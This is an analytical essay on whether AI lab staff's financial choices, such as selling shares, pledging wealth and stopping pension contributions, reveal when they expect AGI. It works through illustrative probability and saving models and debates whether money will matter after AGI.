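# What AI lab staff do with their own money, and what it shows about when they expect AGI

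## Short timelines, lab pay, and how a money choice can be evidence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Many founders and employees of the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say AGI is a few years away. At least one says it has arrived. Here, "insiders" means current and former staff and founders of these companies, not researchers at outside safety groups. Insiders sell company shares when the company lets them, pledge part of their wealth to charity, and hold pension accounts meant for their sixties.

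Locking money away until 2055 seems at odds with expecting machines to do nearly all intellectual work by 2029, and selling an employer's shares seems at odds with expecting that employer to build those machines. Each choice also has ordinary explanations, such as a tax break, a mortgage or an adviser's rule against keeping all one's wealth in a single company. Whether these choices contradict what insiders say depends on what exactly they claim, which choices they are free to make, and how much more likely someone who expects AGI soon is to make a given choice than someone who doesn't.

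### What insiders say about dates

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a "short" one means within about ten years. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years off, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. Earlier that year he estimated three to five years, although news outlets disagree about his previous figures. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a hard test for it, which is to train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

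Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Brockman used the term more loosely, calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The columnist M.G. Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that it had become a marketing term. AGI has arrived in Brockman's sense, but people still have to pay rent, so only belief in a stronger form of AGI could give them much reason to stop saving.

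Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would exist by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo reported his forecast alongside one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who thought AGI would probably come before Donald Trump's presidency ends in January 2029. Both forecasts are nearly two years old, and Amodei's runs to the end of 2027.

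The most explicit recent forecast comes from a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher (Fortune, 2024) who now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization. In November 2026, the group predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody slows development substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at just 50%.

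Kokotajlo's group attaches probabilities to its dates, which Hassabis, Amodei and Altman did not do in these remarks. For personal finance, the probabilities matter more than the central date. A person who gives AGI by 2029 a 60% chance and a person who gives it 98% can both say "two to three years", but the first still sees a 40% chance of reaching 2030 without AGI and with pensions working much as they always have.

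Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of when lab employees expect AGI. OpenAI's staff used to vote every year on when it would arrive, mostly as a way to bond. Hao reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020) that their estimates differed widely and that half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035.

The closest recent evidence comes from interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Most of the current lab researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas, and former lab researchers had mixed views.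 The sample was small and not meant to be random (the interviewers invited 182 people), and seeing a clear path to automating AI research doesn't show when someone expects AGI.

Many more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement of July 2026 that asks for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In a piece also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of 1,134 signatories from the statement's website. Of these, 533 were at Anthropic, about a tenth of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Signing is good evidence that an employee worries about the speed of AI development, but it doesn't commit them to a year for AGI.

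Surveys of the wider field give later dates, though they go out of date quickly. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, and notes that the wording of the question changes the answers substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has more recent forecasts, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, and 2037 among the public. That milestone falls well short of AGI, so most of the experts probably expected AGI noticeably later than Hassabis does.

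### Reasons to discount the talk

Forecasts of AGI have commercial uses. They help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. They presumably help with hiring too, since a researcher with several offers has a reason to pick the company that seems closest to a historic invention. Some of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed complained that investors reward labs for over-promising, whereas reviewers reward academics for criticism.

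Sincere belief can also mislead. The interviewees described "deep believers" leaving universities for the labs, colleagues who tend to think alike, and leaders who encourage talk of self-improving AI at work. If so, a hundred employees who share a timeline may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. Employees can reply that they have watched progress up close and seen one objection after another fail. Insiders do not all agree, though. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not by itself produce human-level AI.

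Some lab staff also say things that go against their own interests. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Axios, which reported both statements, added that the people raising the alarm also have the strongest incentives to keep the race going. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

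This is why choices about money can be useful evidence. Someone who makes a wrong forecast loses almost nothing, but someone who empties a pension account because of it is poorer for decades. Economists call statements that carry no such risk "cheap talk", and they give more weight to choices that would hurt people if the beliefs they stated were false.

Not every money choice passes that test. Selling shares at a record price is little sacrifice, whatever the seller believes about AGI, and a public pledge to charity earns immediate admiration. Pension choices are costly but private. Outsiders usually learn of one because the insider mentions it in an interview or a post, and it is as easy to make a claim about one's pension as about AGI. Even a costly and well-documented choice can show only that a person is sincere, since a whole office can stake its savings on the same mistaken belief.

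### How labs pay their staff

AI labs pay staff a salary and give them a stake in the company. The stake takes several forms, and for early employees it can be worth far more than all the salary they will ever earn.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If the share is later worth more, the employee can exercise the option (pay the old price and receive the share) and gain the difference. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price, the average option was worth about $80, so the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards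 at least $91 billion, for a total of about $235 billion. By one outside estimate, nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper.

A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once they meet certain conditions. The employee pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value even if the share price falls, whereas an option becomes worthless if the price drops below the exercise price and stays there. For years, OpenAI used its own instrument, the profit participation unit, which gave staff a claim on the future profits of a company that capped its investors' earnings. Its 2025 restructuring replaced that arrangement with ordinary stock.

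Employees own none of this on their first day. Grants vest, or become theirs, in instalments, typically over four years, and anyone who leaves early normally forfeits the rest. Staying until a vesting date is therefore a money choice too, although salary, colleagues and a sense of mission are also reasons to stay.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. They have no public market, and the company can usually block a sale to an outsider or buy the shares itself first. Wilson (2026) explains in *AI liquidity* that employees may also owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the bill. The usual remedy is a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell some shares at a set price, either to investors or back to the company. One share trader quoted by Wilson calls these sales "a release valve". Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic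 took out an estimated $14 billion through private sales in the five years to June 2026.

A stock market listing creates a public market for a company's shares, but insiders commonly face a lockup, a period after the listing when they may not sell some or all of their shares.

These rules limit what we can infer from an employee keeping their shares. Anthropic ran its first buyback in May 2025, so an employee who still had every share in 2024 had not visibly chosen to keep them. The rules also bunch sales together. When a company opens a window for the first time in a year or two, people sell to pay for houses, taxes and school fees they have been waiting to cover, so the date of a sale depends more on when the company allows it than on anyone's view of AGI.

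### From a choice to a belief

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study what consumers want, and its simplest form assumes their circumstances are known. Inferring when someone expects AGI is harder, because a choice depends on both beliefs and wants, and an observer sees neither.

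A small illustrative model makes the difficulty plain. Call the value of spending a dollar today 1. Let p be the chance a person gives to AGI coming soon, a the value to them of a saved dollar if it does, and b the value if it does not. The person saves when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > 1.

Suppose two employees both expect AGI soon, with p at 80%, and both put b at 2. The first accepts the claim that money loses its value after AGI, so a is 0, the left side is 0.4, and the employee spends. The second thinks a saved dollar will be as useful then as now, so a is 1, the left side is 1.2, and the employee saves. A third employee, who doubts that AGI is near and puts p at 20%, will also spend if a is 0 and b is only 1.2, since the left side is then 0.96. Inferring short timelines from spending and long timelines from saving would therefore give the wrong answer for the second and third employees.

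An observer can ask how much more often believers make a choice than doubters do. This is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the choice if the person holds the belief divided by its probability if they do not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person holds the belief after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones. The observer starts with a 50% probability (odds of 1 to 1) that an insider has short timelines.

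| What the insider does | Chance if timelines are short | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Observer's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells shares in a tender offer | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | about 49% |
| Sells none | 10% | 5% | 2 | about 67% |
| Stops all pension saving | 20% | 2% | 10 | about 91% |
| Goes on saving | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | about 45% |

A sale changes the estimate by about one point, because nearly everybody sells. Stopping all pension saving changes it much more, because so few doubters would do it. But an insider who keeps paying into a pension is only slightly less likely to be a believer, because on these figures four in five believers do the same.

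Refusing to sell is stronger evidence than selling, but that result depends on guesses about two small percentages. If 8% of doubters keep everything instead of 5%, the ratio drops from 2 to 1.25 and the estimate from 67% to about 56%. The starting estimate also matters. An observer who began at 10% and then learned that the insider had stopped all pension saving would end at about 53%, rather than 91%.

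Weak signs add up to strong evidence only if they are largely independent. If an employee sold in eight tender offers, applying the ratio for a sale eight times would lower the estimate to about 39%, but that treats every sale as fresh evidence. Someone who sells a fixed share of their stock whenever they can is carrying out a single decision, so all eight sales together are little more evidence than the first sale alone.

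We also hear mostly about unusual choices. People repeat the story of an insider who cashes out a pension because of AGI, while the hundreds who left their contributions unchanged say nothing. We can't estimate from a few striking cases how common such people are, so the 20% in the table is still a guess.

### Three beliefs behind one choice

Most money choices depend on at least three of the insider's beliefs: when AGI will come, whether it will go well, and whether their own company will profit from it. The table includes only the first, and only as short timelines or not.

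People who expect AGI soon can disagree about how it will turn out. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, in a post that Axios quoted. A colleague could agree with him about how fast AI is moving but expect widespread abundance. Both might stop saving for old age, one because they fear they won't live that long and the other because they expect to have everything they need. So even a choice that strongly suggests short timelines may not show whether the person is hopeful or afraid.

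Whether an employee keeps or sells shares depends more on the third belief. An employee can be sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still sell, because they expect a rival to build it first, competition to push prices down, or a government to take control of the technology or tax away the gains. Someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away can keep every share because they expect selling coding tools to businesses to be a good business in the meantime.

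Someone can have doubts of this kind without holding any view about AGI. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron after the listing that Anthropic had to grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything", and that Chinese competitors could become a structural threat to it. To take a made-up example, an employee might think there is an 80% chance of AGI within five years, an 80% chance that it goes well if it comes, and a 40% chance that their own company makes large profits if it does go well. Multiplied together, these figures give about a 26% chance that AGI comes soon, goes well and makes the shares pay. That employee has short timelines but would still have good reason to sell at a high enough price.

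## The argument that money will not matter after AGI

Some people who expect AGI soon also believe that savings will be worth little or nothing once it arrives. In the model above, they set a, the value of a saved dollar if AGI comes soon, close to zero. If they are right, it makes sense for people with short timelines to stop saving, but if they are wrong, doing so could be their most expensive mistake.

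### Abundance and extinction

People who claim that money will not matter after AGI expect either that AI and robots will make goods plentiful enough for everyone or that AI will kill everyone. In both futures, the marginal value of money (how much better off one more dollar makes a person) would be near zero.

Extinction would make savings worthless, but only in the futures where it happens. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% within a decade. A 10% risk would reduce the expected value of long-term savings by about a tenth. The risk of extinction alone makes saving pointless only for someone who is nearly certain it will happen.

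The hopeful form of the argument is incomplete, because abundance makes an extra dollar less useful but may also make an invested dollar grow. Suppose public payments and falling prices make a person 100 times richer without any savings. Economists commonly assume that extra spending would then be one-hundredth as useful to them as it is today. If a dollar they invested has grown to buy 100 times as much, the two effects cancel, and saving it was as good as spending it. If usefulness instead falls with the square of spending, another common assumption, extra spending is one ten-thousandth as useful, and the saved dollar does them only as much good as a cent spent today. So abundance makes savings redundant if the usefulness of extra spending falls faster than investments grow, or if the investments never pay out.

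### Musk, OpenAI and Balwit

In January 2026, Elon Musk told listeners to the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," and added, "It won't matter." Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded the AI company xAI, so he counts as an insider here. His reasoning, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, is an extreme version of the hopeful argument. He expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and humanoid robots to eventually outnumber people. Everyone would then enjoy a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income", and even people without savings would get better medical care than today's within five years. Musk admitted he was more optimistic than most, and he worried that people whose jobs no longer matter might lose their sense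 of purpose.

Gizmodo noted in *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* that Musk had just gone to court over a $139 billion pay package when he already had an estimated $700 billion. In June 2026 the stock market listing of his rocket company, SpaceX, made him the world's first trillionaire. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* that leading up to the listing, he repeatedly said money would one day be irrelevant.

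This tells us little about what Musk believes, though it looks like hypocrisy. Whether or not AGI comes, he doesn't need another $139 billion to buy anything he might want in old age. Shares also carry votes, and a person who expects AI and robots to remake the economy has a reason to want control of the companies that make them. Because Musk is already so rich, his advice would cost him nothing if it were wrong, but it could cost his listeners a great deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months' expenses saved for an emergency.

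OpenAI put a more cautious version in writing. It warned investors in its for-profit arm that they might find it hard to foresee "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported the warning alongside a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The warning expresses uncertainty about money's future, but it also has an ordinary legal use, since investors who have read it will find it harder to complain if they never see a profit. SoftBank and the other investors presumably thought money was likely enough to keep its role.

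Altman has also described a future in which ownership matters enormously. He once said that if OpenAI built AGI it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything anyone could ever reach from Earth. He added that no single group of investors should have that. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes this remark next to the warning about money. OpenAI's old cap on investors' profits fitted both statements, because it limited what backers could take if the company ended up with nearly everything. OpenAI has since removed the cap, and in June 2026 it filed confidentially to list on the stock market. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman published a list of goals around the same time, which included giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

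Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Dario Amodei at Anthropic, wrote in *My last three years of work* that she was 25 and that the next three years might be the last in which she had a job (Balwit, 2024). The title later became *My last five years of work*. Fortune (2024) took the essay as a sign that even senior people in technology now expected AI to replace them.

Balwit assumed that a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) or other transfers would meet people's needs. She said this assumption "may feel like cheating", but it let her ask whether people could be happy without work. She acknowledged that no government had adopted a policy for this situation, and she expected electricians, gardeners and plumbers to keep working for much longer than five years. A reader who stopped saving because of the essay would be relying on an assumption that she chose not to defend.

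### Why capital might matter more

L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, thinks that "money won't matter" is probably the opposite of the truth. The argument starts with how hard it is to buy talent today, because gifted people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognise them, and many won't work for whoever pays the most. For example, Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX and gave it much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has been far more successful.

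AI that can replace human labour removes these obstacles. Anyone who can pay for the computing power can run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they want, so money buys results more reliably than ever. People without money can no longer earn it by selling their labour. At present, someone who goes broke at 30 can start again because an employer will pay for their time. If no employer needs anyone's time, what people own when AI takes over the work largely determines what they can own afterwards.

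Scott Alexander added to this argument in an early 2025 reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If everybody has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes grow at the same rate and the ranking never changes. Governments would also have less reason to close the gap between rich and poor. They educate and look after their citizens partly because a strong state needs productive workers, and that motive disappears when AI does the work.

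The best case in L Rudolf L's essay is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives well but nobody can move up in society. L Rudolf L doesn't predict mass hunger, but thinks goods will still have prices, because even an enormous supply is finite and something has to determine who gets what. L Rudolf L accepts that this makes personal finance more important over the next two to ten years, but would be "slightly sad" if a reader gave up something more ambitious to build up capital at Anthropic.

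In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain that capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour need each other today. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. This is one reason capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. If robots can hold the hammers, capital stays productive however much of it there is, and its share of income heads towards 100%.

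Income inequality would then come to resemble wealth inequality, which is much greater. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution stand at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and share ownership at well over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel conclude that without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. They advise anyone who cares about their place in the wealth ranking to accumulate capital early, get into private companies with valuable AI technology, and take large risks, although most who do so "will probably go bust".

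Lab employees already own the kind of asset this advice recommends. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when AGI will arrive, so an insider could accept their whole argument whether they expect AGI soon or much later. But insiders who accept it and expect AGI soon have a reason to follow the advice quickly.

By 2026 people in San Francisco had a name for this worry, the "permanent underclass", meaning those who haven't made their fortune by the time AI takes over the work and can never make one afterwards. The journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times in April 2026 that most people she knew in the AI industry thought "the median person is screwed" (the essay is excerpted in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse*, 2026). Her neighbours included young researchers with million-dollar salaries. Their fear shows that short timelines can make people in this world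 keener on money, though it doesn't show that the economics is right. An engineer who expects machines to do all the work by 2030 and dreads the underclass has a strong reason to save as much as possible.

### What would still be for sale

When goods are cheap, extra money matters for the things AI cannot make more of. Alexander's list includes land on Earth and authentic works of art, and Trammell and Patel imagine "quadrillionaires" bidding for the world's most beautiful beach. Their price depends on what rival bidders can pay. If everyone becomes 100 times richer, the beach costs about 100 times as much and goes to the same person as before. A person's ability to buy these things therefore depends on their share of total wealth.

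Few people need a famous beach, though, and much of what looks scarce is actually plentiful. According to Trammell and Patel, the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from its location near other people, which may matter less when nobody commutes.

Status and influence are harder to dismiss as reasons to want money. If money can buy any amount of superhuman labour, it can buy research, persuasion and political campaigns, and people with more of it will shape more of the future. Some people in this debate even think about shares in distant stars and galaxies. Alexander points out that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in our galaxy, so there are plenty of stars to go round, although somebody would still have to divide them up. After AGI, someone who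 wants a comfortable old age may have almost no use for a second million dollars, but someone who wants to influence events or give away very large sums may want as much money as they can get.

### Redistribution, expropriation and the small nest egg

If governments share out the gains, the underclass never forms and private savings lose most of their importance. Most people in a modern society have no job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners or carers, and welfare states already support them. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that solutions to economic insecurity therefore already exist and that productive technology makes them easier to carry out. Trammell and Patel partly agree. They expect redistribution to get easier while democracy lasts, because a state would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to motivate hard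 work. Alexander finds it "pretty likely" that voters would tax the fortunes of immortal plutocrats who do not work.

L Rudolf L is less hopeful and cites the historical finding that only war, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever reduced inequality by much. Owners can also move their capital to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investments earn 5% a year, an investor with equal holdings in two countries needs about a decade of reinvesting all returns in the lower-tax country to have twice as much there as in the other. At 100% a year it takes only a year, so a government that raised taxes when others did not would quickly lose its tax base. Citizens of countries with no large AI industry might also be left out of payments funded by American AI companies. This uncertainty about redistribution gives a cautious person a reason to save.

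Savings would also become worthless to their owners if the state seized them. Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, from June 2026, describes the future economy as a pyramid, with AI and robots doing all the work at the bottom, the state at the top, and a thin layer of shareholders in between. The shareholders produce nothing and command no army, and they keep their wealth only while the state respects their property. Today a government that seizes companies frightens off the people who run them, but obedient AI would simply work for its new owner. Borretti therefore argues that in a serious war the state would take the shares, including those in Anthropic and OpenAI.

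Borretti says the answer depends mainly on how much political power the rich have, and considers that power small. That is debatable, since legislators own shares and so do millions of voters with pensions. *Against the Permanent Underclass*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise doubts that owners could remain a permanent elite, but it accepts that returns on capital would probably soar and that an underclass might exist for a time. Someone saving for their own old age doesn't need their wealth to last for generations, so saving would be worthwhile even if the state took their property after 30 years.

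A more practical objection is that most people can save only thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars before AGI, and it isn't obvious that this changes their place in a world of trillionaires. Alexander imagines that investments grow a thousandfold a year in the first years after AGI and that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who starts with no savings and invests half of that income has $25 million a year later. A neighbour who invests the same amount plus $100,000 in savings has $125 million. At equal growth rates the neighbour stays about five times richer permanently. Both can afford any ordinary comfort, but the neighbour's savings matter if they bid for something scarce, such as the same beach.

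The small saver may also fail to get those returns. Ordinary investors can't buy shares in every start-up, even through an index fund, which tracks only listed companies, and middlemen take a cut. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that this gets worse in fast-growing sectors, where businesses often need little outside money. Alexander still prefers index funds because picking winners is risky, and points out that IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet. A modest portfolio would secure a lasting share of the future only if wealth were so secure that billions of people with nothing could never claim part of it, and if the very richest also left small shareholders alone. A society might meet both conditions, but that seems hard to do.

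Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on Astral Codex Ten. He described outcomes in which a few oligarchs own everything as only "a tiny shoreline" between "the vast ocean of total annihilation" and a continent of plenty. Even in those outcomes, he joked, Amodei's pledge to give away a tenth of his wealth would leave everybody else with a moon.

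These objections to saving are strongest for the distant future. They are weaker for the years when AI is taking jobs and governments have not yet agreed on what to pay people who lose them. Two or three years' living expenses could spare someone real hardship then, even if everybody is rich by 2060. That is a reason to keep savings accessible, though, and most pension accounts restrict early withdrawals.

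### Four futures

The table below sorts the possibilities into four futures and describes the marginal value of money in each. The numbers are invented. They show what a saved dollar is worth to two employees, compared with a dollar spent today, and how likely each employee thinks each future is. Both think there is an 80% chance of AGI within five years and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no chance of it later in their lives.

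| Future | Marginal value of money | Value of a saved dollar | First employee's probability | Second employee's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in their lifetime | High: people still grow old, stop work and live on savings | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| AGI with shared abundance | Low: everyone can have most of what they want, and extra money buys mainly status and rare goods | 0.1 | 50% | 30% |
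| AGI with wealth mostly kept by its holders | Possibly very high: wages disappear and investments grow | 5 | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | Zero if nobody survives, hard to predict if some do | 0 | 25% | 10% |

The expected value of saving a dollar is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. For the first employee it is 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.70, which is less than 1, so the first employee spends the dollar. For the second it is 0.40 + 0.03 + 2.00 + 0 = 2.43, so the second employee saves it. Both are acting rationally, and they have the same timeline and values. They disagree mainly about who will own the wealth that AI creates.

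Either employee could switch between saving and spending without changing their mind about AGI. The first employee, like Alexander, thinks the third future very unlikely, but would start saving if a saved dollar were worth more than 11 in that future, instead of 5. Someone who expects investments to multiply a thousandfold, and who wants influence more than comfort, could easily value a saved dollar that highly. The second employee might read Borretti and conclude that the state would seize private fortunes soon after AGI arrived. A saved dollar would then be worth nothing in the third future, the total would fall to 0.43, and the second employee would spend.

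## Saving for retirement when AGI may come first

A 30-year-old who pays into a pension gives up spending now to spend more after about 60. Doubting that money will still be useful by then is a reason to save less, but a simple model suggests it is rarely a reason to save nothing.

### How much to save when money may stop mattering

Suppose a life has two periods, working years and old age. A person earns 1 in the first period, saves a share s of it, and lives on the savings in the second. Let m be the probability that savings will still matter in old age. Otherwise, whether the future is abundant or catastrophic, having saved makes no difference. Let β be the person's patience, where 1 means they care about old age as much as about the present.

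Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that doubling a person's spending always adds the same amount to their well-being. The person then picks the s that makes

ln(1 − s) + βm × ln(s)

as large as possible. Saving slightly more costs them well-being at a rate of 1/(1 − s) in working years and gains it at a rate of βm/s in old age. At the best s these rates are equal, which gives

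s = βm / (1 + βm).

With logarithmic utility, the return on savings doesn't affect how much to save. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also means that saving less is enough, and the two effects cancel.

With β = 1, the person saves 50% of their income if savings are certain to matter, 33% if m is 0.5, and 17% if m is 0.2. So someone who sees an 80% chance that money will become useless still saves a third as much as someone who is sure it won't. This is because reaching old age with nothing would be terrible if people still need money, and the first dollars saved do the most to prevent it.

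Few people save half their income. The model starts that high because it gives old age the same length as working life and leaves out state pensions. Setting β to 0.5, to represent a shorter retirement, lowers the three figures to 33%, 20% and 9%.

David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how people could survive global catastrophes, has proposed a simpler rule. You estimate the chance that transformative AI (AI that changes most of the economy and society) will *not* arrive before you retire, and you save that percentage of what you would otherwise have saved. The table compares this rule with the model, assuming that only transformative AI could make savings useless. It also shows a more cautious person, for whom the usefulness of extra spending falls with the square of spending, and whose savings earn no return.

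| Chance that savings will matter | Model with logarithmic utility | More cautious person | Denkenberger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| 20% | 17% | 31% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 18% | 2.5% |

Denkenberger's rule cuts saving further because it doesn't account for how much more valuable each remaining dollar becomes as savings shrink. He acknowledged that his first calculations supported saving somewhat more than the rule recommends, but thought people were more likely to use a simple rule. He made exceptions for people whose employers match contributions generously and for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon. He suggested that readers who care about doing good donate much of the money they no longer save.

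The rule also assumes that nobody needs savings after transformative AI arrives, but people who expect abundance and people who expect an underclass disagree about this. In the model, m is the total probability of futures in which money keeps its value, with or without AGI. An insider who sees an 80% chance of AGI before retirement, but thinks savings will still matter in half of those futures, would have an m of 60%. They would save 37.5% of their income, three-quarters of the normal amount.

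Other wealth makes a bigger difference. Let w be the money a person will have in old age without saving anything more, measured as a fraction of their income in working years. With β = 1 and no return on savings, the best share becomes

s = (m − w) / (1 + m),

or zero if that is negative. If w is 0.5, a person who is certain that money will matter saves 25%, and one who puts m at 0.5 saves nothing. If w is 1 or more, neither of them saves anything. An early employee with millions of dollars in shares could therefore neglect their pension without having any opinion about AGI.

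People can also stop saving for a few years and start again if AGI does not come. Many forecasts of AGI will have proved right or wrong within five or ten years, so the break can be short, which costs less than stopping for good. Even so, if investments earn 5% a year after inflation, someone who skips the first five years of a 40-year career loses a quarter of their final pension. To make up for it, they have to save a third more in each of the remaining 35 years. A highly paid engineer can probably afford that, but legal limits on yearly contributions may force them to save some of the extra money outside a pension account.

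### When short timelines are a reason to save more

The model assumes people save only to have something to live on. Savings could also determine who owns the AI that replaces human workers, as Trammell and Patel expect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds this possibility to a standard model of economic growth, which leads people in the model to save more.

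In Maresca's model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and households divide up that control according to how much capital they own on that day. A household's share is proportional to

(its capital / average capital)^λ,

where λ measures how much wealth counts. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 4, a household with twice as much capital gets 16 times as much.

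Every household therefore tries to get ahead of the others before AGI arrives. With λ at 1, households at first save around 80% of what the economy produces. Without the race, they save less than usual because they expect to be much richer later, and for several years they live partly off their capital. Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves heavily to increase its share, but since all of them do, no household's share grows and they all give up years of comfortable spending.

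Interest rates also rise, even though more saving normally lowers them. In this model, only capital earns a share of the AI labour, so borrowers have to compensate lenders for the share they give up when they lend money instead of investing it in capital. One-year rates reach 10% to 16%, depending on whose AI forecasts the households believe, compared with about 3% without the race.

No real economy saves 80% of its output, and the result depends on strong assumptions: all households share the same timelines, which come from forecasters who follow AI closely, and growth jumps to 30% a year once AI arrives. But the direction of the result matters more than its size, because an insider who accepts Maresca's premise has a reason to save more the sooner they expect AGI.

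The premise gives small savers less reason to save than it seems to. Maresca thinks λ may be well above 1, because control of AI could concentrate among the very richest. In that case, competing to build wealth before AGI would be worthwhile only for people who are already among the richest, such as a founder with billions of dollars.

### What interest rates can show

If many people saved less because they expected AGI soon, interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 and developed it later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, want to borrow and spend now. Fewer people then want to lend, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) have to rise to attract lenders. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. The three economists concluded that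 either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades or the markets were badly wrong.

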